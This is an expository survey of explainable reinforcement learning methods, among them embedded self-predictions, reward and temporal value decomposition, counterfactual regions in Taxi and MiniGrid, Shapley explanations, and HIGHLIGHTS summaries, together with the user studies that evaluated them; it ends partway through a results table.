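In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) designed an agent that predicts several named consequences of each action and calculates its Q-values from those predictions. Their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model works in four steps.

1. The designer chooses features, which are quantities that a person can understand. For Lunar Lander, they include changes in distance, velocity and tilt, the use of each type of engine, and whether the craft lands safely. One version of Cart Pole has eight yes-or-no features, two for each state variable, based on which regions are safe.
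2. For each action, a neural network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate in the future. Such a prediction is a generalized value function, or GVF.
3. A second network, the combining function C, turns the list of predictions into one Q-value.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

A GVF has the same form as an ordinary value, with a feature in place of the reward. If F is the list of features, the GVFs for policy π satisfy

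Q_F(s, a) = F(s, a) + γ E[Q_F(s′, π(s′))]

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states that may follow. Suppose a feature equals 1 whenever the pole is at a safe angle, and the pole will be safe for three steps and unsafe afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the GVF is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If a feature is the change in some quantity at each step, its GVF is roughly the total change to come.

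The Q-value is then

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Reward decomposition is a special case, in which the features are the reward parts and C adds them up. A designer could also use the total reward as the only feature and let C return it unchanged. That agent could learn good Q-values, but its explanations would contain only those Q-values.

### Why the agent must choose by its predictions

A designer could instead train GVFs alongside an ordinary agent and display their predictions next to its choices. The display might show that the cart will stay on the track longer after a push to the left, and the agent might push left. But the network that chose the action never used this prediction and may have responded to something else, so the display would describe a consequence of the choice without giving the agent's reason for it.

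The ESP model computes each Q-value from its predictions alone, so any difference between two actions' Q-values comes from differences in their predictions. An explanation in terms of the features can therefore be faithful to the model even when the predictions are wrong.

### The training loop

The two networks depend on each other. The predictions describe what will happen under the greedy policy, and that policy depends on the Q-values, which the agent calculates from the predictions.

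Lin and colleagues train both networks together with a variant of the deep Q-network, or DQN. After each step, the agent stores the old state, the action, the reward, the features and the new state. Training repeatedly draws a random batch of these records. For each record, it finds the best action a′ in the new state using older copies of the networks, marked here with a prime, and sets two targets:

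Target for the predictions: F + γ Q′_F(s′, a′)

Target for the Q-value: r + β Q′(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward and β is its discount factor. If the episode has ended, the targets are just F and r.

Training uses the prediction error to update only the first network and the Q-value error to update only the combining function. Without this separation, the first network could start to output numbers that help estimate reward but no longer measure fuel use or pole angle, which would make the labels in the explanation wrong.

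Lin and colleagues proved that a table-based version of the method converges. It sorts the possible lists of predictions into a finite number of cells and stores one Q-value for each cell. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The agent must keep updating every action in every state, with the learning rates that ordinary Q-learning requires.
- The features and cells must carry enough information. If one update of the predictions puts two state-action pairs in the same cell, one ordinary Q-learning update must also give both pairs the same expected value.
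- A sufficiently small change in the predictions must not move them to another cell.
- The older copies must stay fixed for long enough between refreshes.

The greedy policy then converges to the optimal policy with probability one. If the interval between refreshes is long enough, the predictions come as close as desired to the correct values for that policy.

The second condition would fail in Lunar Lander if fuel use were the only feature. A landing and a crash that used the same fuel would share a cell, although one earns 100 points and the other loses 100. The third condition fails for predictions exactly on the border between two cells, so the proof assumes that none settle there. The fourth keeps the copies fixed long enough for the predictions to settle. The predictions then stop moving between cells, so the Q-value stored in each cell can settle too. Lin and colleagues left open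 whether a stronger result holds when the copies are refreshed after every update. The theorem doesn't cover the neural networks in their experiments.

### Dividing the value gap with integrated gradients

If the combining function is a weighted sum, each prediction's contribution to the value gap is its weight times the difference between its values for the two actions. In a neural network, the effect of one prediction can depend on the others, so no prediction has a single fixed weight.

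Lin and colleagues solve this with integrated gradients, a method originally designed to score how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. They start from the predictions x_b for the less preferred action and move in a straight line to the predictions x_a for the preferred one. The weight of prediction i is the average sensitivity of C to that prediction along the line:

w_i = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂x_i (x_b + t(x_a − x_b)) dt

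If the combining function is C(x, y) = xy and the predictions are (1, 2) for the less preferred action and (3, 4) for the preferred one, the output rises from 2 to 12, a gap of 10. The sensitivity to x equals y, which rises steadily from 2 to 4 and averages 3. The sensitivity to y equals x, which rises steadily from 1 to 3 and averages 2. Each prediction increases by 2, so the contributions are 3 × 2 = 6 for x and 2 × 2 = 4 for y, which add up to 10. Using only the starting sensitivities, 2 and 1, would give a total of 6.

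The contributions always add up to the gap, apart from small numerical errors, and Lin and colleagues treat an explanation as faithful if it meets this requirement. But other ways of dividing the gap meet it too. If x changes first and y second, x contributes 2 × 2 = 4 and y contributes 3 × 2 = 6. The total is still 10, but y now looks more important than x. So the size of a bar depends partly on the choice of a straight-line path.

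The display has one bar for each feature and marks the bars that belong to the minimal sufficient explanation.

### Learning curves and the accuracy of the predictions

Requiring an agent to base its choices on a short list of predictions could make it worse at the task. Lin and colleagues tested this by comparing ESP agents with two ordinary DQN agents. One had the same two-stage network but no training on the features, and the other had only the second stage, connected directly to the state. They trained each agent ten times with different random seeds.

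In both Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable near the end of training, and all the agents reached their best performance after about the same amount of experience. Ten runs could be too few to detect a small difference, but there was no sign of a large loss in performance.

The researchers also checked the predictions against simulator runs from a set of test states. The prediction error was small by the end of training in both tasks. In Cart Pole, it first rose sharply and then fell. An untrained agent always fails quickly, so its future is easy to predict, and prediction becomes harder as the agent learns to keep the pole up.

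The test states came from running the agent's own policy, so a low average error is weak evidence of accuracy in situations the agent rarely reaches.

### A dangerous descent and a mirrored cart

In one Lunar Lander example, the craft was falling fast and rotating clockwise. The agent slightly preferred the main engine to the right engine, and strongly preferred it to the other two options.

| Alternative to the main engine | Main reasons for the preference | Minimal sufficient explanation |
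|---|---|---|
| Left engine | Velocity and safe landing | Safe landing |
| Do nothing | Velocity | Velocity |
| Right engine | Distance and right-leg contact | Not specified in the discussion |

The first two explanations make physical sense, because the left engine would speed up the rotation and doing nothing would leave the fall unchecked. Lin and colleagues call the reasons for the narrow preference over the right engine more arbitrary, though still consistent with intuition.

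Agreement with intuition can mislead because people can often think of a reason afterwards. In another example, when the lander had almost touched down, the landing bar unexpectedly favoured doing nothing over the preferred action. The researchers suggested that this might be arbitrary, or that doing nothing might bring a quicker landing, but the display alone couldn't show which was correct.

Cart Pole allows a stricter check because its physics is symmetrical. Changing the sign of every number in the state swaps left and right, so the best action should swap too. An experimenter can use this to find a mistake without knowing the exact values.

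Lin and colleagues began with a cart near the right edge and moving right, with the pole almost vertical. The agent preferred to push left, mainly because of the cart's position. In the mirrored state, the cart was near the left edge and moving left, so the agent should have pushed right. It still preferred to push left, which would drive the cart off the edge. The minimal sufficient explanation now referred to the pole's angle instead of the boundary.

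The two Q-values alone would have revealed the wrong choice. The explanation also showed that the agent was giving the pole too much weight and the left boundary too little. The researchers suspected that the agent had rarely encountered such states in training, and they recommended more training on the left side of the track. They didn't report whether this corrected the fault. They were the only participants, and they left user studies for later.

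### Agents with continuous actions

Lunar Lander also has a continuous version, in which an action is a set of engine settings rather than a choice from a short list. Agents for such tasks often use an actor-critic design, in which one network, the actor, chooses an action and another, the critic, estimates that action's Q-value and guides the actor's training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* gives the critic a separate output for each part of the reward.

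The researchers tested this on Lunar Lander, two versions of Bipedal Walker, Hopper, Half Cheetah, Walker 2D, Ant and Humanoid. All except Lunar Lander involve teaching a simulated body to move. Their first attempt did worse than the ordinary agent, which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimation. Taking the lower value separately for each part of the estimate can give a total below that of either critic, so the researchers instead took every part from the critic with the lower total. They also added a method for balancing conflicting updates, after which the agent matched or slightly exceeded the ordinary one overall. The balancing slowed training, from 142 steps a second to 26 on the harder version of Bipedal Walker.

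With a continuous range of actions, there is no obvious second action for a contrastive explanation. The paper therefore measures the influence of each reward part, which is roughly how far the agent's action would shift if a designer removed that part. It compares one small improvement to the action with and without the part. Because the total Q-value is a weighted sum, all the other parts cancel out, and the measure becomes

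influence of part i = λ |w_i| ‖∇_a Q_i(s, a)‖

where λ is the step size and w_i is the part's weight. The last factor is the steepness with which that part's value changes around the chosen action. A large bonus has little influence if the agent expects to receive it whatever it does.

Across ten training runs in Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence, while the influence of crashing started high and then fell. This result used a different agent and a different measure, and it supports the earlier finding about shaping. However, influence also reflects only small changes to the current action.

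The separate values also revealed a fault in the environment. After touchdown, the simulator waits many steps before giving the landing reward. The state doesn't change during that wait, so the agent can't predict how soon the reward will arrive, and its landing prediction flattens. The researchers added a measure of the time since the craft stopped moving. In a test on the last 25 steps of successful landings, the typical prediction error fell from 5.61 to 1.05.

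In the harder version of Bipedal Walker, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, and the agent tended to stand still. The researchers gave the penalty almost no weight at first and gradually restored it, which sped up progress.

### Splitting a value by time

A total can also hide when the consequences will occur. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* illustrates this with a drone in a small grid. One route leads to a treasure worth 4 points, and the other passes four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected rewards at successive steps are as follows.

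| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, to the treasure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down, past the coins | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes bring 4 points before discounting, so the whole value gap comes from the earlier arrival of the coins.

The method replaces the single Q-value with a list of the expected rewards at each of the next steps, followed by the total expected from all later steps. The list adds up to the Q-value. The method trains each entry on the entry one place earlier in the next state's list, because a reward five steps away will be four steps away after the next move. Training only the total did not recover the correct entries.

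The researchers retrained agents for the Atari games Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, and the new agents performed about as well as the originals. They also used Seaquest for a contrastive example. In a Space Invaders scene, the agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps, but its predictions for the later rewards were spread over several possible moments. In Breakout, a saliency map for the next reward highlighted the ball, while one for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. These explanations apply to the retrained agents, which may differ from the originals in individual decisions.

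*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* breaks general value functions (GVFs) down by time step. The method learns the expected total of a feature up to each future step, then subtracts the previous step's total to find how much to expect at that step. If the feature records whether an event occurs, the result is the probability that the event will happen at that step.

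The researchers added fuel and random traffic delays to Taxi, a grid-world in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, and tested the method there. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was likely to make the delivery directly, but with 9 it was likely to refuel first. In another state, they compared moving south, which the policy preferred, with moving east. The time-by-time display showed both the reason to go south, an early pickup and delivery, and the risk, a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. Moving east led to a longer trip with a stop for fuel.

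Taxi is small enough that these probabilities can be calculated exactly. The mean squared errors were below 0.001 for every event, but some individual predictions were far off. A contrastive explanation needs predictions for both the action the policy chose and an action it did not choose. The largest error was about 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a chosen action, compared with 0.78 for an action not chosen.

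## Taxi and MiniGrid: exact checks and tests with people

Taxi is small enough that researchers can check exactly where an agent's choice of action changes. MiniGrid, a toolkit for building small grid-worlds with walls, goals and coloured objects, allows the same kind of check. Both also suit studies with people, because a newcomer can learn the rules in a few minutes.

The standard version of Taxi is a five-by-five grid with four landmarks (red, green, yellow and blue) where passengers wait and get off. It has no fuel or traffic. Each state consists of the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location (a landmark or the taxi itself) and the destination. That gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 combinations, of which 404 can occur in play.

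In MiniGrid, the agent has a position and a direction, and it turns or moves forward. Experimenters can add coloured objects and choose the reward for each. A blue square has no obvious meaning, so participants who treat it as dangerous have probably learned to do so during the study.

### Searching outward from one state

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) explains a single action by finding how far the state can change before the agent acts differently. Each explanation has two parts. The robustness region contains every state that can be reached from the starting state through small changes without changing the agent's action. The minimal counterfactuals are the nearest states in which the agent acts differently.

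"Nearest" needs a measure of distance. In Taxi, moving the taxi by one row or column counts as 1, and so does any change of passenger location or destination. A state with the taxi two rows lower and the passenger at another landmark is therefore at distance 3. Two states are neighbours if the distance between them is 1.

The search has four steps:

1. Start a queue with the state to be explained.
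2. Take the next state from the queue and look up the policy's action there.
3. If the action is the same as in the starting state, add the state to the region and put its unvisited neighbours in the queue. If the action is different, record the state as part of the boundary and go no further in that direction.
4. When the queue is empty, pick out the boundary states closest to the start.

The search can't miss the nearest change in Taxi. Every state closer than that change has the same action as the start, so it belongs to the region, and the search visits all of that state's neighbours. For larger environments, a shorter version stops once it has found all the nearest changes, without mapping the rest of the region.

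The method needs only the policy's choice in each state, not its network weights or Q-values. The explanation is faithful because it records the policy's real choices instead of approximating them with a simpler model, but it doesn't show whether those choices are good.

### Three stages of a taxi agent

Elashkin and Grumberg compared an untrained agent, a half-trained one and a nearly optimal one, and examined two states in detail. In the pickup state, the taxi is in the top left corner with the passenger, who wants to go to the yellow landmark. In the driving state, the taxi is one column to the right and the passenger is waiting at the yellow landmark, at the bottom of the grid.

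| Agent | Action in the pickup state | Size of region | Action in the driving state | Size of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | North, into a wall | 9 | Not given | Not given |
| Half-trained | Pick up | 3 | North | 1 |
| Nearly optimal | Pick up | 3 | South | 125 |

For the untrained agent, the nine states in the region had no obvious connection, and small changes led to arbitrary actions. After training, the states in the region for picking up differed only in the destination, which doesn't affect whether the taxi can pick someone up. One of the four destinations fell outside the region, probably the one where the passenger was already waiting. Moving the taxi by one cell, or the passenger to another landmark, made the agent drive instead.

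In the driving state, the half-trained agent chose north although the taxi was already in the top row, and any single change to the state altered its choice. The nearly optimal agent went south in 125 connected states, a quarter of all combinations, as long as the taxi stayed in the upper part of the grid.

Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that regions shrink with training for actions that need precision and grow for general driving. Their detailed evidence covers one state of each kind, and the pickup region had already reached its final size halfway through training. Size alone is a poor measure of skill, since an agent that always drove south would have a region of 500 states but would never deliver a passenger. A reader has to check whether the action is right across the region, which is possible in Taxi because the best action is easy to work out.

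The results also depend on how the designer describes the state. Moving the passenger from one corner to another counts as 1, while driving the taxi the same distance counts as several steps. A designer who measured the passenger's location in rows and columns would get different nearest changes from the same policy.

### Corridors and fragile choices in MiniGrid

The MiniGrid test used an empty six-by-six room with a goal. In one state, the agent faced down, with the goal below and to the right, and it moved forward. The region had 16 states and formed a corridor in which the agent kept moving forward even if it started slightly to one side. The nearest changes that made it turn instead were sideways shifts.

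In another state, the agent also moved forward, but the region had only two states. Placing the agent one cell higher made it turn right. Elashkin and Grumberg call this choice brittle and warn that a small disturbance would change it. They also found states in which the agent would turn toward a wall if its direction changed, a fault that an average score did not reveal.

A small region was a sign of precision in the pickup state, but here the researchers treat it as a sign of weakness. The interpretations differ because a taxi can pick up a passenger in only one place, while moving forward is useful in much of an empty room. Even so, the value gap between moving forward and turning may be tiny, since an agent in an open room often has several routes of nearly equal length. STACHE shows where the agent's preference changes but not how strong the preference is on either side.

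### Shapley values on a 2×4 grid

Another way to explain an action is to divide the credit for it among the features of the state, such as the agent's row and column. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, do this by measuring how much each feature changes the result when it becomes known. Because the change depends on which other features are already known, the Shapley value is an average over all possible orders:

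φᵢ = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C)]

Here n is the number of features, C is a set of features that doesn't include feature i, and f(C) is the result when only the features in C are known. The sum covers every such set. If the result is the probability of an action, f(C) is the average probability of that action over the states that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits each state.

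*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) uses a grid that makes the calculation easy to follow. It has two columns and four rows, with one cell missing. The agent starts in either cell of the bottom row with equal probability, loses 1 at each step and gains 10 on reaching the top row. The missing cell is directly above the left-hand start, so the best policy goes east from there and north everywhere else.

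On average, the best policy makes seven decisions in two episodes, one in the left-hand start and two in each of the three cells it passes through on the right. It therefore goes east in 1/7 of its decisions. If we know only that the agent is in the bottom row, the probability of going east is 1/3. If we know only that it is in the left-hand column, the probability is 1, because the agent never visits the other cell in that column where it would have to choose an action.

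| Order of revealing the features | Contribution of the column | Contribution of the row |
|---|---|---|
| Column first | 1 − 1/7 = 0.857 | 0 |
| Row first | 1 − 1/3 = 0.667 | 1/3 − 1/7 = 0.190 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.762 | 0.095 |

The two values add up to 0.857, the difference between going east for certain and going east with the average probability of 1/7. Most of the credit goes to the column. If some episodes started higher up in the left-hand column, where the agent goes north, the column would be less informative and its share of the credit would fall, even though the policy would be the same.

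This explanation compares the agent's choice with its average behaviour, not with a particular alternative. Without discounting, going east from the left-hand start is worth 6 and bumping into the missing cell is worth 5, but the table doesn't show this difference. Beechey and Şimşek also calculate Shapley values for the expected reward and for the agent's estimate of it. These divide the value of a state among its features, so they don't compare two actions either.

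### How close the approximation comes

Two features give four sets, but the number of sets doubles with each extra feature. FastSVERL, Beechey and Şimşek's method, therefore trains two neural networks to approximate the calculation. The first learns f(C) by predicting the probability of an action from a state with some features hidden. Many states look the same with those features hidden, so the best prediction is the average probability across them, which is f(C). The second network learns the contributions, and a final correction makes them add up to the right total.

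The researchers compared both networks' outputs with exact values in the 2×4 grid and in two versions of Mastermind, a code-breaking game. The smaller version had 53 states and 8 features. The larger had over 100,000 states and 15 features, about the limit for exact calculation. All the networks reached a low error, though mistakes in the first network made the second less accurate. In the smaller Mastermind game, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. For probabilities, an error of 0.01 would mean a typical mistake of about 0.1, as large as the row's whole contribution in the example above. A reader would therefore need the exact error to trust small contributions.

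Tests in the grid also revealed a problem with reusing old data. Beechey and Şimşek trained the first network on moves the agent had made earlier in its training, and gave more weight to moves the final policy was likely to make. The network did worse with the raw weights than with no weighting, but it did better than with no weighting once they scaled the weights to add up to one in each batch.

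The researchers had no exact values for a Mastermind game with at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, so they could check only that training converged reliably. Reliable convergence is much weaker evidence, because the second network's explanations may accurately reflect the first network's mistakes. The researchers also did not establish whether the explanations help people, and they called for user studies.

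### Influence predictors

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested their explanations on people. Their method answers a person who expected the agent to do something else. It uses an influence predictor for each source of reward, such as a goal or a type of dangerous object, and trains these predictors on the agent's experience without changing the agent. The training target for source c is

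|r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from that source, s′ is the next state and U_c is the predictor's current estimate. The maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, so a high prediction means a strong influence, whether good or bad.

HRA in Cliffworld used the same kind of update, in which each part is updated using its own best action. Here the agent doesn't act on the predictions, so they can't make it walk into a wall. The predictor for danger estimates the penalty the agent would receive if it headed straight for the danger. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.5, so a penalty of 1 counts as 1 when it is one step away, 0.5 at two steps and 0.25 at three.

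A reward difference explanation can miss how close a route passes to a blue square. A careful agent that never touches a blue square has an expected penalty of zero on every route, so the danger bar would be empty. The influence predictor still gives a higher value to a route that passes close to the square.

A program produces the explanation by simulating the agent's own path and the path that starts with the person's suggested action. It averages each influence along each path and finds which path has the higher average. A template turns the result into a sentence, such as one saying that going down would take the agent through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that "going up feels safer". The average can hide a brief danger, because passing close to an obstacle once affects the average less on a longer path.

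The agent never uses the predictors, so the researchers had to check whether the explanations were faithful. They subtracted the negative influences from the positive ones and chose the action with the highest result, which matched the agent's action 72% of the time. The match rose to 83% in places where an influence was above 0.1, which for a danger means within about four steps. These places made up at least 20% of the environment. At higher thresholds, the match was above 90%. The explanations are therefore most reliable near a goal or a danger, and less reliable in the open space between them.

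### Up or down?

The researchers recruited 81 participants online for the MiniGrid study. Each watched an agent, shown as a red triangle, that had to reach a green square. The agent received up to 1 point for reaching the square, less if it took longer, and lost 1 point for stepping on a dangerous object. Participants knew that some coloured shapes were dangerous but not which ones.

At the decision point in each of three episodes, participants predicted whether the agent would go up or down. The first prediction was always wrong, because the program chose the dangerous shape after the participant had answered. This gave everyone a mistaken mental model to correct. The dangerous shape stayed the same for the other two episodes.

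After each prediction, all participants saw the agent's real choice. One group saw nothing else. The others also saw an experiential explanation, a heat map of the agent's values, or the average Q-value along each path, such as 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down.

| Explanation | Second episode correct | Third episode correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90.48% | 95.24% | 85.71% |
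| Average Q-values | 80.95% | 80.95% | 66.67% |
| Heat map | 78.95% | 78.95% | 63.16% |
| None | 75.00% | 70.00% | 55.00% |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The percentages come from groups of about 20 people, so the lead over the Q-value group is a difference of four people (18 out of 21 compared with 14 out of 21). A larger study could show whether that lead is real.

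The experiential explanation also named the dangerous object, which the other explanations did not. The Q-values showed that the agent preferred one path by 0.18 on average, which explained that choice but gave no information about a new room. Written comments support this reading, since 71% of the experiential group reasoned with the kind of information their explanation had given them, compared with 28% for Q-values and 21% for heat maps. The study therefore shows the benefit of naming a cause, but it can't separate this from the benefit of using words instead of numbers or colours.

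A second study, with 96 participants, used Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Alabdulkarim and colleagues replaced the pictures of its objects with unrelated ones so that knowledge of the original game wouldn't help. Correct predictions rose from 40.63% to 71.88% after an experiential explanation. They stayed at 28.13% after an explanation that gave only the agent's values, and fell from 37.50% to 34.38% with no explanation. This time the experiential group did significantly better than both other groups.

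### Judging whether an update helped

People may also need to compare two versions of an agent. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied this in a MiniGrid world with coloured balls, lava and a goal. The total score was a sum of five terms:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Collecting a blue ball | +4 |
| Collecting a green ball | +2 |
| Collecting a red ball | −2 |
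| Entering lava | −3 |
| Each step | −0.1 |

The researchers trained six policies in advance with different weights, so that they differed in how much they avoided lava or in which balls they preferred. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the current agent and corrected any actions they disagreed with. The program then picked, from a set of similar policies, the one that agreed most often with all the corrections so far. Participants knew that the update could make the agent better or worse.

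Each participant saw updates in one of four ways:

- **Control:** a message that the agent had changed, with no demonstration and no choice.
- **Same board:** the old and new agents side by side on the board where the participant had given feedback.
- **Random board:** the two agents on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- **Salient contrast:** the two agents on a board where their scores differed most.

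Participants then accepted or rejected the update, except in the control group. The researchers analysed results from 280 people and counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over the 18 boards.

Salient contrast led to the most correct choices, and its advantage was greatest when the update had made the agent worse. In those cases, participants who saw a salient contrast chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the same-board group, which therefore accepted most of the harmful updates. The same-board group had seen only one board, and a policy that does better on one board can do worse on the others. When the researchers instead asked which policy was better on the feedback board itself, the same-board group did best.

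The evidence for the overall advantage is probably weaker than the reported tests suggest. The test statistics are too large for a comparison with one result per person, so the tests seem to count each round as a separate observation. But one person's answers tend to be similar across rounds, so treating them as independent makes a difference look more certain than it is.

Salient contrast found the board with the biggest difference by using the same point values that determined which policy was better. In practice, a system with such precise information about a person's preferences could compare the policies' scores itself, without asking the person. Without that information, it would have to estimate which differences mattered to the person. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing boards may not work in other environments.

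### Accuracy and satisfaction

People rated the demonstrations similarly despite these differences. Average satisfaction was 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for salient contrast and 4.61 for a random board, with no statistically significant differences. In Crafter, too, the ratings for most qualities didn't differ significantly between groups, although the experiential group predicted far better. In the MiniGrid study by Alabdulkarim and colleagues, ratings and accuracy agreed more closely. Experiential explanations had the highest average rating for everything except trust, and 88.89% of the participants who found their explanation useful made both predictions correctly.

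Gyevnar and Towers prefer to use tasks with right and wrong answers rather than ratings, because ratings may depend on who takes part and how a question is worded. Researchers also often borrow questionnaires without the training in survey design needed to use them well. Gyevnar and Towers think an explanation should change what people can do, which they call actionability. They compare several ways to measure it, using their grid of farmers, soldiers and skeletons as the example.

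| Measure | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Easy to check in most environments | May be easy to guess; shows little about long plans |
| Identifying the agent's goal | Easy to measure | Needs several agents with different rewards |
| Identifying its next sub-goal | Informative about longer plans | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Changing the state so that the agent acts differently | Easy to check whether the action changes | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |
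| Time taken to answer | Easy to measure | Very noisy |

The state-changing task might involve moving a villager three tiles closer to a soldier to give the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton. In a world as small as Taxi, a search like STACHE's could find the smallest change, so an experimenter could mark every answer exactly.

Each task is also unsuitable for testing some explanations. If an explanation states the agent's next action, participants can predict that action by copying the explanation, without understanding the agent. Alabdulkarim and colleagues avoided this by explaining one episode and testing people on the next. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, because some answers are easy to get right without one. In the MiniGrid study, that group got both predictions right 55% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random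 guessing.

Gyevnar and Towers still want researchers to collect opinions. People may not adopt an explanation they dislike, however accurate it makes them. Ratings also show whether people's confidence matches their performance, and someone who is confident but wrong may be worse off than someone with no explanation. Opinions can also show a benefit that the main score misses. Solomon and colleagues found that the same-board group gave the highest ratings for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent, and on that board they also judged the change most accurately.

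## Pac-Man and driving: choosing which moments to show

How much people learn from watching an agent depends on which moments they see. Solomon and colleagues' participants were best at judging an update on a board where the old and new agents' scores differed most. In a longer task such as Pac-Man or motorway driving, an agent makes thousands of decisions, most of them routine, and nobody can watch them all. One way to choose which to show is by the value gap, which estimates how much depends on each decision.

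In Pac-Man, the agent moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. A power pill turns the ghosts blue for a short time, and the agent can then eat them for extra points. Researchers have used both a simple version with four moves and the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions and gives the agent only images of the screen.

### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

HIGHLIGHTS is an algorithm that makes a short video summary of an agent's play. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give each state an importance score, which is the value gap between the best and worst actions:

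I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

A high score means that the agent estimates one wrong action would greatly reduce its future reward. In Amir and Amir's driving example, the decision to take a motorway exit is important because missing it can cause a long delay, but a turn in a city is not important if taking the next turn instead leads to a similar arrival time.

The algorithm builds the summary while the agent plays. With the settings from the experiments, it works as follows:

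1. The agent plays 50 games, and the program calculates the importance of every state.
2. The program adds states to the summary until it has five. After that, a new state replaces the least important one in the summary if its own score is higher.
3. For each chosen state, the program saves a clip of 40 consecutive states, including the ten that follow it.
4. After choosing a state, the program ignores the next 50 so that the clips don't overlap.

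The most important states may all be alike, such as five narrow escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state only with the most similar one already in the summary. Suppose a full summary includes an escape with an importance score of 90, and its least important state is a power pill with a score of 40. If a new escape scores 95, the basic algorithm drops the power pill and shows both escapes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead replaces the old escape with the new one and keeps the power pill.

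### When an ordinary state looks critical

The table below gives invented Q-values for four moves in three states. In the third state, the agent has hardly ever tried one of the moves, and its estimate for that move is far too low.

| State | Q-values, best to worst | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet junction | 100, 98, 97, 95 | 5 | 2 |
| Ghosts on three sides | 100, 20, 15, 10 | 90 | 80 |
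| Quiet junction with a neglected move | 100, 99, 98, 0 | 100 | 1 |

HIGHLIGHTS ranks the third state first, although three of its moves are almost equally good and the agent would never choose the fourth. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score may not make sense when there are many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) found in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* that the score did not work well in Ms. Pac-Man. Two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions, so the lowest Q-values could be arbitrary. The researchers instead used the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, which puts the ghosts first in the example.

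But the new score can miss danger. If two moves are equally safe and the other two are fatal, the gap between the best two is zero. This matters in Ms. Pac-Man because some actions duplicate each other. Moving left and moving diagonally up and left often have the same effect, so an agent that has learned both correctly will give them the same value, even when every other direction leads to a ghost.

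Both scores also rely on the agent's Q-values. If a badly trained agent hasn't learned that a state is dangerous, it may give all its actions there similar values, and the summary will then leave out the moment a person most needs to see. Amir and Amir suggest combining the scores of several agents to reduce this problem.

### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents' average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents, with the game score hidden, and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf. They earned a bonus for choosing the better player.

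In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips and clips from the start of the agent's play. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading for the 200-game and 2,000-game agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. Amir and Amir suggest that the best agent took more risks early on and that participants mistook this for poor play.

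The second experiment, with 48 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with the basic version and random clips. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was clearly better than the basic version only for the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents, where it raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold. Participants often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. That clip led them to the right answer, but a summary doesn't show how often such an event happens, and Amir and Amir warn that people may give single events too much weight.

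Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, people comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident.

### What saliency maps added to the clips

A clip shows what the agent does but not which parts of the screen influenced it, so Huber and colleagues added saliency maps, shown as green highlighting on the video. Their method starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and works backwards through the network, dividing that number among the neurons in each layer until it reaches the pixels. In the layers that process the image, it mostly follows only the largest contributor at each step, which keeps the highlighted area small.

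The study used three Ms. Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. One learned from the ordinary game score, one earned points only for power pills, and one had an extra penalty of 100 for being eaten. The 133 participants were in four groups, which saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or randomly sampled ones, with or without saliency maps. Random sampling favours situations that occur often.

Participants first selected up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and described the strategy in their own words. The researchers scored these answers against a key they had written in advance, adding points for correct objects and subtracting them for wrong ones. Participants then made three choices between pairs of agents, as in the earlier study.

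| Clips | Saliency maps | Average score for objects | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
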